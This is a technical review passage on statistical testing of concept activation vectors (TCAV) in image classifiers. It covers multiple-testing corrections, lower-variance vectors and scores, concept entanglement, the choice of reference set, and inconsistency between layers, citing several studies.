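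Analysts who screen many concepts and can accept a few false positives often control the false discovery rate instead. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* defines this rate as the expected value of $V/\max(R, 1)$, where $R$ is the number of significant results and $V$ is how many of them are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the melanoma study also uses. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and declares the first $k$ results significant.

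This can greatly reduce the number of controls needed. If 10 of 50 concepts beat every control, each of them needs a p-value of at most $10 \times 0.05/50 = 0.01$, so 99 random concepts are enough. If only one concept beats every control, the procedure is as strict as Bonferroni and the analyst again needs 999.

Three papers deal with harder versions of this problem:

- *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) draws random directions in a layer and screens them for relevance, much as geneticists screen genes for links to a disease. Its guarantee requires independent tests, so it can't reuse samples from one direction to the next, which makes the search expensive.
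- Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, treat the case in which each p-value rests on a limited number of null draws and is therefore uncertain. They propose one rule with an exact guarantee and another that finds more effects but has a less strict guarantee.
- *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) replaces p-values with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if there is no effect. Its procedure controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on each other, which suits concepts that overlap.

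None of these corrections can fix a test with the wrong null distribution. With 500 redraws of one meaningless concept set at an affine head, the t-test still gives a false positive about 85 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.001.

### Power, effect size and non-significant results

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. For the affine-head example, the table shows how much the average zebra logit must differ between striped and random photographs for the test to have 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. The differences are in standard deviations of the logit across individual photographs, and they apply when the analyst uses many redraws and plenty of controls.

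| Concept photographs | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 (50 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Once the redraws have averaged out the noise from the reference sets, adding more hardly changes these figures. The remaining noise comes from the choice of concept photographs, and only more photographs can reduce it, so an analyst gains more from collecting extra pictures of stripes than from running another 500 redraws.

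With too few redraws, the test can miss a real effect at an affine head. With 30 redraws and sets of equal size, about 6 of 99 random concepts score 0 in every run or 1 in every run. Even a real concept that scores 1 in every run ties with these and has a p-value of about 0.07. With 500 redraws, such ties are rare, and the same concept would usually have a p-value of 0.01 or 0.02.

Ties return when the reference sets are large. If they are ten times the size of the concept set, about half of the random concepts give the same score in all 30 runs, and no concept can be significant. Comparing logits avoids these ties.

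A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If random concepts at a layer all score between 0.48 and 0.52, a concept that scores 0.54 beats every control, even though it raises the output for just over half the class. It helps to report the concept's multi-run score next to the middle 95 per cent of the control scores, together with $B$, the number of redraws and the size of the sets.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that the network ignores the concept. The melanoma study tested this with 16 classifiers, each trained to detect one known skin feature. A classifier passed if its feature had the highest average TCAV score and differed significantly from random concepts in at least 6 of 8 settings. Only 11 passed, and the failures included all four classifiers with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Post hoc Explanations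 may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* reports that concept methods also struggled to detect a network's reliance on blur, even when the researchers tested for blur.

If a concept has opposite effects on the two halves of a class, its signed score is 0.5, and adding photographs will not make that score significant.

To argue that an effect is absent or negligible, the analyst has to decide in advance which scores count as negligible, say 0.4 to 0.6, and show that the whole confidence interval lies in this range. The interval has to include the uncertainty from the concept photographs. In the affine-head example, suppose 50 photographs have a multi-run score of exactly 0.50 after thousands of redraws. The 95 per cent interval for the score from an unlimited supply of such photographs still runs from 0.03 to 0.97.

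## Scores and concept vectors with less variance

With only 50 concept photographs, the confidence interval for a score at an affine head can cover nearly the whole scale. More photographs would narrow it, but the analyst may have no others. The analyst can also reduce the score's variance using the existing photographs, either by computing a concept vector that depends less on individual photographs or by replacing the sign of each sensitivity with a value that changes gradually near zero.

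### Averages instead of boundaries

Many analysts obtain the concept vector from a linear support vector machine (SVM). This classifier makes the gap between the two sets as wide as possible, with a penalty for examples that end up inside the gap or on the wrong side. Its vector has the form

$$v = \sum_i c_i\, y_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ are the activations of example $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for concept examples and −1 for reference examples, and $c_i$ is a weight. The weight is zero for every example that lies clearly on its own side, so the examples near the boundary determine the vector.

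Suppose a layer has two activations. Of 50 concept photographs, 49 lie around (4, 0) and one lies at (1, 0). Of 50 reference photographs, 49 lie around (−4, 0) and one lies at (−1, 0). The SVM vector points from the stray reference photograph to the stray concept photograph, along (2, 0). If a redraw puts the stray reference photograph at (−1, 1) instead, the vector becomes (2, −1), a turn of 27 degrees. The difference of means gives each photograph a weight of one fiftieth, so it turns by only 0.15 degrees. In layers with thousands of activations, many photographs can lie near the boundary, so the gap between the two methods is probably smaller.

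Aslam and colleagues recommend an alternative, SignalCAV, which is the slope of each activation when regressed on the label. With two labels, that slope is the difference of means. They compared SignalCAV with the SVM on three image classifiers and the language model RoBERTa, computing 30 vectors per concept. The data were celebrity photographs (CelebA), skin lesions (ISIC), synthetic shapes (SCDB), ImageNet, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the average standard deviation of the signed score, first with the SVM and then with SignalCAV.

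| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.042 → 0.000 | 0.149 → 0.003 | 0.082 → 0.000 |
| ISIC | 0.268 → 0.111 | 0.314 → 0.229 | 0.251 → 0.123 |
| ImageNet | 0.134 → 0.047 | 0.127 → 0.079 | 0.120 → 0.040 |
| SCDB | 0.120 → 0.123 | 0.132 → 0.070 | 0.095 → 0.106 |

With SignalCAV, the standard deviation was lower in 11 of 13 cases and slightly higher in the other two, both for networks on the synthetic shapes. For RoBERTa and the Wikipedia comments, it fell from 0.162 to 0.000.

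The contrasts are largest for the necktie concept. The earlier score of 0.533 ± 0.507 came from an SVM at the Inception layer Mixed_7c. SignalCAV scored 1.000 ± 0.000 at that layer and at the other 14 layers tested in the three image networks, while the SVM reached that score at only five of the 15. Classification accuracy was above 75 per cent for every reported score, so it did not indicate that the SVM's score at Mixed_7c was unreliable.

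Both analyses used the same network, layer and concept, so the wide spread at Mixed_7c came from how the vector was computed. An analyst who had used only the SVM might have dismissed neckties as irrelevant. A large spread therefore does not prove that a concept is irrelevant, and it makes sense to try a second type of vector before concluding that it is.

The steady score of 1.000 doesn't prove relevance either, although Aslam and colleagues take it as a sign that SignalCAV found the right direction. At an affine head, the difference-of-means score depends only on which of the two sets has the higher average logit. Blond people are much rarer among necktie wearers than among everyone else, so a network that based its output only on hair would also score 1.000.

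### Agreement between layers

Aslam and colleagues also measured how well the scores at each layer agree with those at the averaging layer, using one minus the average absolute difference between the scores. SignalCAV usually increased this agreement. For RoBERTa, agreement with the last layer used was 1.000 at all five earlier layers with SignalCAV, compared with 0.44 to 0.70 with the SVM.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed. In Inception and ResNet, the averaging layer only averages the last convolutional layer's activations over each picture. The order of averaging over the picture and over the photographs doesn't matter, so the difference-of-means score must be identical at both layers when the same photographs are used. The measured agreement between these layers was 1.000 on CelebA, ISIC and ImageNet. Agreement is not guaranteed for an SVM, because it fits a new boundary at each layer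 and the earlier layer has many more activations.

The weaker result came from ImageNet, where the concept was "striped" and the classes included zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. Four layers before the averaging, agreement in ResNet-50 was 0.35 with SignalCAV and 0.54 with the SVM. In Inception, it was 0.44 and 0.72. Aslam and colleagues suspect the difference of means gives a worse direction when the task is complex, and recommend the SVM in such cases.

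However, SignalCAV still had the smaller spread on ImageNet, and less noise can lower this measure of agreement. If the effect of stripes really reverses between two layers, steady vectors will score 1 at one layer and 0 at the other, while noisy vectors might average 0.7 and 0.3, which looks like better agreement.

Scores that hardly change between redraws can still differ greatly between layers. For DenseNet-121 on CelebA, SignalCAV had an average standard deviation of 0.003, but the agreement between the averaging layer and the layer just before it was only 0.200, which means the scores at these two layers differed by 0.8 on average.

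### FastCAV and averaged classifiers

Schmalwasser and colleagues proposed another vector based on averages in *FastCAV* (2025), mainly to save computing time. They compared it with the SVM in speed and quality, and found that it led to similar insights when used for TCAV. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept set. With $n_1$ reference and $n_2$ concept examples, this gives

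$$v_{\text{fast}} = \bar a_2 - \frac{n_1 \bar a_1 + n_2 \bar a_2}{n_1 + n_2} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}\,(\bar a_2 - \bar a_1)$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the mean activations of the reference and concept sets. FastCAV therefore has the same direction as the difference of means and gives the same signed score for every input. Only the length differs. It is half as long with 50 examples in each set, and 91 per cent as long with 500 reference examples.

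An earlier paper, *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020), kept the linear classifiers but fitted ten of them to different random examples and averaged their coefficients to get the concept vector. It tested how well a vector for "tail" retrieved pictures of cats in the image classifier VGG16. With the original method, the share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18 to 86 per cent over 50 random seeds, with a standard deviation of 20.85 percentage points. Averaging ten classifiers reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points, and averaging 100 brought no further gain.

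This is only indirect evidence for signed scores, because retrieval is a different task. Soni and colleagues also changed several things at once. For example, they altered the images slightly to push the two sets further apart, so averaging can't explain all of the improvement.

Averaging vectors is different from averaging scores. If the vectors are differences of means from equally sized batches, their average equals the vector computed from all the data together. A multi-run score is computed from signs taken within each batch before averaging, when the noise is still large.

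### A smooth replacement for the sign

Even with a precise concept vector, the vote jumps when the sensitivity crosses zero, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as a full positive vote and one of −0.001 as none. α-TCAV, the method of Schnoor and colleagues, removes this jump by replacing the vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. A sensitivity of zero then counts as one half. With a very large $\alpha$ the vote is again 0 or 1, and with a very small $\alpha$ every input counts as about one half.

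A single $\alpha$ doesn't suit all inputs, because the same noise in the vector causes more noise in the sensitivity of an input with a longer gradient. The method therefore divides each sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard deviation $\tau_i$ over redraws of the vector. The class score for $m$ inputs is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = z_i^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(v)\, z_i$$

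where $z_i$ is the gradient for input $i$, $\mathrm{Cov}(v)$ is the covariance of the concept vector, and $\kappa$ sets the steepness on the new scale.

For the Inception layer with 131,072 activations, the covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries. With a difference-of-means vector, the analyst doesn't need it. Taking the dot product of $z_i$ with the activations of every concept and reference photograph gives two lists of numbers. The sensitivity is the difference between their means, and

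$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the reference list}}{n_1} + \frac{\text{variance of the concept list}}{n_2}$$

The ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is thus the statistic of Welch's t-test, applied to photographs instead of redraws.

To see the effect on the five inputs from the first section, suppose each coordinate of the vector (0.8, 0.6) has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\kappa$ is 1.

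| Input | Sensitivity | Its standard deviation | Ratio | Smooth vote | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| D | −2.2 | 0.45 | −4.9 | 0.00 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.63** | **0.8** |

B and E have the same sensitivity, but E's gradient is much longer and the sign of its sensitivity is much less certain, so E's vote is closer to one half. With the second vector, (0.6, 0.8), the smooth score is 0.47. The tilt that cut the plain score from 0.8 to 0.4 changes the smooth score by only 0.16.

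### Two settings for the steepness

**Calibrated, $\kappa = 1$.** Each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured sensitivity $S_i$. The measured sensitivity is normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation $\tau_i$. If all true values were equally plausible before the measurement, the true value is normally distributed around $S_i$ with the same standard deviation, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(S_i/\tau_i)$.

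The weak point is the assumption about which effects were plausible beforehand. If most of the concepts tested have practically no effect, a score of 0.97 for one of them overstates the evidence for an effect. The probability also concerns only the direction of the effect, so a high score is possible even when the effect is tiny.

The **matched** setting, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives a score with the same expected value as a multi-run score over $s$ batches, but doesn't need the batches. Given the vector from all the data, the vector from one batch is normally distributed around it, with $s-1$ times the full-data vector's covariance. A batch therefore gives a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi\big(S_i/(\sqrt{s-1}\,\tau_i)\big)$, which equals the matched vote. For five runs, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the two vectors in the example score 0.57 and 0.50.

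Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched score never has a larger variance than the multi-run score, for a single input or for a whole class. The matched score averages over the random ways the data could fall into batches, instead of depending on how they happened to fall. The proof assumes normally distributed vectors and a known covariance, so the result holds only approximately when the covariance is estimated.

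### What remains when the effect is zero

If a concept has no effect on an input, the ratio of the sensitivity $S_i$ to its standard deviation $\tau_i$ follows a standard normal distribution. This holds however many examples are used to compute the concept vector, because more examples shrink both quantities at the same rate. Adding examples therefore never eliminates the variation in the score, though the amount of variation depends on the type of score.

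As before, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the plain score and 0.22 for the average of five runs. The calibrated score is $\Phi$ of a standard normal variable, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. The matched score has a variance of $\arcsin(1/s)/(2\pi)$ by Sheppard's formula, so its standard deviation is 0.18 for $s = 5$ runs.

The table compares the scores for a single input, or for a whole class at an affine head. The last column assumes a true effect twice the standard deviation of the sensitivity computed with a vector that uses all the data.

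| Score | Standard deviation, no effect | Below 0.1 or above 0.9, no effect | Average score, real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, all data in one vector | 0.50 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Average of five runs | 0.22 | 6% | 0.81 |
| Matched to five runs | 0.18 | 1% | 0.81 |
| Calibrated | 0.29 | 20% | 0.92 |

The matched score has about a third less variance than the score averaged over five runs, and both have the same average for a real effect. The calibrated score gives real effects more extreme values, but a fifth of concepts with no effect also score below 0.1 or above 0.9.

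At an affine head, the choice of $\kappa$ doesn't affect a test against random concepts. For a given concept, every input has the same ratio there, and both smooth scores rise with that ratio, so they rank the concepts in the same order and give the same p-values. Both improve on the plain score, which is 0 or 1 for every concept and so can't rank concepts that share a value.

The standard deviation $\tau_i$ has to include the noise from both the concept photographs and the reference set. Estimating it by redrawing only the reference set makes the scores overconfident. With 50 random photographs as the concept set and 500 as the reference set, the calibrated score at an affine head should be below 0.05 or above 0.95 in 10 per cent of cases. If $\tau_i$ leaves out the noise from the concept photographs, this rises to 62 per cent.

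### The bird experiment

Schnoor and colleagues compared these scores in their bird experiment, which used ten attributes and ten classes from CUB, a collection of photographs labelled with species and attributes. They kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained a nonlinear classification head on it, using three random seeds. All the methods used the same 250 redraws in each setting. For the multi-run score, they split the examples into five batches.

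The matched score had the lowest variance and stayed close to the average of the multi-run score, as the theory predicts. The plain score had the highest variance. Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. The rank correlation between the matched and multi-run scores was close to one, as was the rank correlation between the calibrated and plain scores.

To judge accuracy, the researchers computed more precise reference vectors from separate data and checked how well each vote predicted the sign of the input's sensitivity along the reference vector. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the vote and the sign (counted as 1 or 0). They left out inputs whose reference sensitivity was within 2.576 standard errors of zero, so these results provide little evidence about concepts with no effect.

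The ranking of the methods depended on how they built the reference vector:

- The **pooled** reference is the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. If most of the red-billed birds belong to one species, this vector points partly towards that species.
- The **species-balanced** reference compares birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averages over species. This removes much of the species difference.

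The calibrated score did best against the pooled reference, and the matched score generally did better against the balanced one. For some smooth scores, the error in the class score relative to the balanced reference grew slightly with more examples. The vectors came from pooled data, so more examples brought them closer to the pooled direction. Schnoor and colleagues conclude that smoothing can account for noise in the vector but can't correct a vector that mixes the attribute with something else.

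### Scores that use magnitude

Another way to avoid the jump at zero is to average the sensitivities themselves. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, define the magnitude score as the average sensitivity over the inputs that the network assigns to the class. They compare it with the same score for random images, using a two-sided t-test. Because the sensitivity is a dot product, the magnitude score equals

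$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \cdot v = \bar z \cdot v$$

where $\bar z$ is the average gradient. A small change in the vector can only cause a small change in this score. For a coherent concept with no effect, the score settles near zero as the concept vector becomes more precise.

Scaling every vector to length one, which is common, changes how random concepts behave, because their direction stays arbitrary however large the sets are. Their scores are then small only to the extent that these directions happen to be nearly perpendicular to the average gradient. Without scaling, the score depends on the vector's length, so FastCAV and the difference of means would give different values.

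A few inputs with large gradients can also dominate the average. In the five-input example, tilting the vector changes the average by −0.32 in total, and input E alone contributes −0.36. An average sensitivity has no natural scale, unlike a share of inputs, so values from different layers are hard to compare.

Schrouff and colleagues add a further objection, which is that a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. The output may rise steeply along the concept vector and then level off almost at once. Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), starts from a baseline such as the activations of a black image. It is the product of two quantities:

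- the distance between the input and the baseline along the concept vector;
- the average sensitivity on the straight path between them.

The class score is the average of this product over the inputs.

On the coloured bars and the objects pasted onto scenes, the signed score for irrelevant concepts was typically either 0 or 1, and it flipped between bootstrap samples. ICS stayed close to 0 for these concepts and was positive for relevant ones.

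They measured success as the score in a network that needs the concept minus the highest score for any class in a network that does not. They took 0.5 as the ideal result for the signed score. This is hard to reach because the highest of several noisy scores in the second network will usually be above one half, even if each averages one half.

Using ICS also changed the conclusions for ordinary photographs. In a network trained on ImageNet, "zigzagged" and "dotted" had signed scores of 0.0002 and 0.176 for zebras, which looked like significant negative effects, but their ICS values overlapped with those from shuffled labels. For basketball pictures, the signed scores were 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, but neither concept's ICS values were distinguishable from those for shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

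For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which both classes are equally likely, they derive a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2(v, w)\,(p - 0.5)$$

Here $w$ contains the class weights and $p$ is the predicted probability of the class. A concept vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the weights can score at most 0.005, whereas its signed score would be 1.

Because the cosine is squared, reversing the concept vector doesn't change ICS at the last layer, or at other layers if the baseline stays fixed. Random concepts have an average signed score of one half by symmetry, but this symmetry doesn't make their average ICS zero. At the last layer, any random vector gives a slightly positive ICS for inputs that the network classifies correctly, so the analyst has to measure the no-effect value.

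Second, a noisy vector makes real effects look smaller. If noise halves the cosine, the score falls to a quarter. Schrouff and colleagues found a similar problem with few concept images. When they reduced the number of examples for the coloured bars from 30 to 0.1 per activation, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45 to 15 per cent. Adding altered copies of the images, such as flipped or brightness-adjusted ones, helped in most layers. An ICS near zero can therefore mean either that the concept is irrelevant or that the vector is poor.

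### Finite steps

Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with an actual step. They move the activations $a$ a fixed distance along the concept vector and record the change in the class probability:

$$s(x) = h_k\left(a + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right) - h_k(a)$$

Here $h_k$ is the probability of class $k$ instead of the logit, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which they set to 10. This accounts for how the output curves between the two points.

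They checked the values for individual images on a network that detects cancer in tissue samples. In its training data, they had raised the contrast of all cancerous samples so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They took the true effect to be the change in the prediction when they altered an image's contrast by 3 per cent. For pairs of images, the finite step identified the more sensitive one 92 per cent of the time at an early layer, compared with 45 per cent for the gradient. At three later layers, the figures were 83 to 91 per cent for the finite step and 68 to 70 per cent for the gradient.

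On clothing pictures with artificial textures, the advantage was smaller (64 against 53 per cent). Pfau and colleagues attribute this to the network, which did not represent a change of texture by the same direction in every image. A better measure of sensitivity can't make up for the lack of a consistent direction.

The improvement applies to individual images, but the score for a whole class still counts signs, so many of them can still flip together. Averaging the changes in probability instead would avoid the jump at zero and give more weight to images whose predictions change more.

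### Lower variance and smaller p-values

All these methods make redraws agree more closely, so a t-test on the redraws gives smaller p-values. For Inception on skin lesions, SignalCAV reduced the average p-value from 0.115 to 0.025. Aslam and colleagues count lower p-values as an advantage, but they don't report how often random concepts pass the test.

The p-value also falls when the vectors agree on an accidental direction. In the earlier example of a meaningless concept set at an affine head, the t-test on signed scores gave false positives 65 per cent of the time with 30 redraws. With the magnitude score and unscaled difference-of-means vectors, the rate rises to 72 per cent. The smoother score measures the accidental difference between the photographs more precisely, so the test detects it more often.

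Random-concept controls are therefore still necessary, and they need to use the same type of vector and the same score as the real concept. Ranking the real concept among random ones works as a test with any of these scores, as long as the analyst measures the no-effect value when symmetry doesn't determine it.

Such controls take less computation with the lower-variance methods. A smooth score needs only one vector per concept set, so 999 random concepts require 999 vectors instead of the roughly 30,000 needed for 30 redraws each.

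## What a significant score does not show

Suppose "striped" scores higher for zebras than each of 999 random concepts. The photographs of striped things then almost certainly differ from random photographs in some way that affects the zebra output, but the test doesn't identify the difference. It may be the stripes, grass, close-up framing or anything else more common in one set. The result also comes from one reference pool, one layer and one trained network, and could change with any of them.

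### A second concept in the vector

A concept vector is entangled if it also points towards a concept that isn't in its label, as in the earlier example of striped photographs that tend to be close-ups. Comparison with random concepts doesn't reveal this, because no property is systematically over-represented in their photographs. Collecting more striped photographs of the same kind makes the problem worse, because it reduces the random error but not the excess of close-ups.

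The earlier power figures for an affine head show roughly how large an imbalance between the concept and random photographs can make an irrelevant concept significant. Suppose stripes have no effect on the zebra logit, but grass raises it by one standard deviation. With 50 concept photographs and a 5 per cent threshold, "striped" will be significant 80 per cent of the time if grass is 40 percentage points more common in the striped photographs than in the random ones. With 1,000 concept photographs, a difference of 9 percentage points is enough to produce the same rate.

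Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated entanglement with their generated Elements pictures. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" scored high too. Yet the second network recognised all 2,374 test pictures containing a striped triangle, so they think it unlikely that the network used colour.

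The concept pictures for "red" probably explain its score. They showed only red objects, and every red object in this version of the dataset was a triangle, so the vector pointed towards triangles as well.

Perfect accuracy shows that the second network didn't need red, but red could still have influenced the logit. Everything red in its training pictures was a triangle, so red was evidence for the class, and a network could raise the logit in response to red without making any mistakes. Recolouring some striped triangles and measuring the logit would show whether this one did.

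Nicolson and colleagues compare the cosines between concept vectors to detect entanglement. "Red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In a third network, trained on pictures where red and triangles only occurred together, their cosine was almost as high as the cosine between two "red" vectors. The misleading scores came from the second network, so a vector can be entangled even when its cosine with the other concept's vector is small.

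*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the same happens with real photographs of celebrities, where concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, get similar vectors. The paper's method fits all the vectors jointly and penalises any pair that isn't perpendicular. After 300 rounds of optimisation, the vectors were nearly perpendicular and still separated images with and without the concept about as well as before.

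A penalty that is too strong would produce perpendicular but meaningless directions, which is why Erogullari and colleagues monitor the separation. Even a moderate penalty can distort a vector if the network represents two concepts by overlapping directions. An analyst who corrects a vector this way should therefore repeat the full test on it, with controls corrected the same way.

### Position as a hidden concept

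A concept vector can also encode location. In image networks that keep a grid of positions, it has a group of entries for each position, and the length (norm) of each group shows how much that position contributes. Nicolson and colleagues plot these lengths as a map, averaged over many redraws because a single vector's map is uneven by chance.

In a skin cancer classifier, the map for "dark borders" was strongest at the top of the image, which suggested that the vector didn't represent borders elsewhere. Flipping the concept images at random barely changed the map. However, it raised the accuracy of the concept classifier, and the scores for possible shortcuts such as dark borders became significant in more layers.

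### Why accuracy is a poor check

Analysts often check a concept vector by how well its classifier labels new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this check on 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. For each object, they trained a classifier on 50 photographs with it and 50 without it. They then collected 50 photographs that this classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the object, and used them as the concept set to train a second classifier.

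The second classifier's training images never showed the object, yet it labelled new photographs correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the first. The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

Some of this similarity comes from the method. The first vector was used to select the photographs for the second, so the second would have pointed in a similar direction even if the first had been a good vector with some noise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test, where they kept the objects in the test photographs but replaced the backgrounds with random images. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test.

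| Type of vector | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to the outlines of the objects | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The vectors fitted to outlines lost only about four points on the pictures with pasted backgrounds, so most of the drop for the other two probably comes from their reliance on the background rather than from the pictures looking unnatural.

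The difference of means gives steadier scores than many classifiers, but it does not prevent this problem. Its accuracy hardly improved when the number of concept photographs rose from 10 to 250, whereas the accuracy of logistic regression kept improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a few counterexamples, such as horses on a beach, hardly change an average.

A better design removes other differences between the concept examples and the reference examples before fitting the vector. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises that all the examples with and without a suspected shortcut should usually come from the same class, to isolate the shortcut. The species-balanced reference in the bird experiment uses the same idea. For stripes, the analyst could compare striped shirts with plain shirts and striped curtains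 with plain curtains, instead of comparing striped things with random photographs.

### The choice of reference set

The vector depends on the reference set as much as on the concept set. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of reference distribution is rather arbitrary, yet changing it can change the vector even if the concept photographs stay the same.

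At an affine head, the choice of comparison pool can reverse the score. Suppose photographs of striped things have an average zebra logit of 2, a general pool of photographs has an average of 0, and a pool of animal photographs has an average of 3. With large sets, "striped" scores 1 against the general pool and 0 against the animals. Both scores would be significant when tested against random concepts drawn from the same pool. The test works correctly in both cases, but the first score compares striped things with photographs in general, and the second compares them with animals.

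Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues also showed that someone who wants a particular result can manipulate the vector to change the sensitivities and therefore the score. They present this as a worst case and leave open how much scores vary under ordinary choices of reference data. Tampering with the concept images can also change the score. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) applied a published attack to images of dots, and the score of "dotted" for zebras at one layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96. A reader can't rule out such tampering without access to the images.

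Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma case shows that a choice made in good faith can also cause problems. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. For each concept, they used 70 images and 30 redraws of the reference set.

The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random skin images as the reference. Nicolson and colleagues then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure, which raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. The scores looked convincing with either reference set. Many agreed across layers, and irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

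By cosine similarity, however, vectors for opposite concepts were often closer to each other than to any others when the "absent" images were the reference. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with everything else. This pattern disappeared with random references.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared reference set caused the similarity. This is plausible because both vectors contrast lesions with visible vessels against lesions without them, so both should point partly towards "vessels present". They conclude that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores.

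A cosine of 0.11 is small, and two concepts that both involve blood vessels could reasonably be somewhat similar. But the label "irregular" implies a contrast with "regular", which neither reference set provides. Using lesions with regular vessels as the reference for irregular ones would test that contrast directly. More generally, the analyst should repeat the analysis with a second, differently composed reference pool and report both results.

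### Disagreement between layers

Even a clean concept vector can give different scores in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues explain this with a strict definition of agreement. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, with $u$ the concept vector in the earlier layer and $v$ the one in the later layer. The vectors are consistent if a step along either has the same effect for all activations $a$ of the earlier layer:

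$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

Differentiating both sides gives $f'(a + u) = f'(a)$, so the slope of $f$ repeats with period $u$. This means $f$ is either linear or the sum of a linear function and a function with period $u$.

Ordinary networks break this condition. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A step of 1 from an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but the same step from an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single step in the later layer can match both changes.

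Sign-based scores can agree under much weaker conditions. By the chain rule, the sensitivity along $u$ in the earlier layer equals the sensitivity along $J(a)\,u$ in the later one, where $J(a)$ is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. The scores are the same if the sensitivities along $v$ and $J(a)\,u$ are positive for the same number of inputs. So the proof explains why scores can differ, but measurements are needed to find out how often they do.

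Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently a concept scores above or below the average random concept across layers. Their measure is $|2(q - 0.5)|$, where $q$ is the share of layers in which the concept scores above that average. It is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. For 16 concepts and six classes in eight layers of ResNet-50, it averaged 0.87, while eight independent coin tosses would average 0.27. But 14 per cent of the concept-class combinations scored 0.5 or less, which means at least two of the eight layers were on each side. On the Elements dataset, the average was 0.84, and 23 per cent of combinations scored 0.5 or less.

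One of the clear contradictions was in Elements, where "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the concept classifiers were more than 93 per cent accurate in both. Images generated to match the concept vectors suggest a reason. For "car", they showed box-like shapes in earlier layers of ResNet-50 and whole sections of cars in later ones, so the same label can stand for different parts of a concept in different layers.

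Using the averaging layer's score for the last few layers is risky when the claim is about a single concept. Aslam and colleagues propose this shortcut because agreement with the averaging layer was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers earlier. But agreement would also be 0.75 if one concept in four scored 1 at one layer and 0 at the other.

He and colleagues instead combine the vectors from all layers into one. In GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the "dotted" score for zebras across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. But they trained the combined vector to minimise this variation, so the agreement between layers isn't independent evidence that the score is right. The average score also fell, from 0.46 to 0.37, and the comparison doesn't show which value is closer to the truth.

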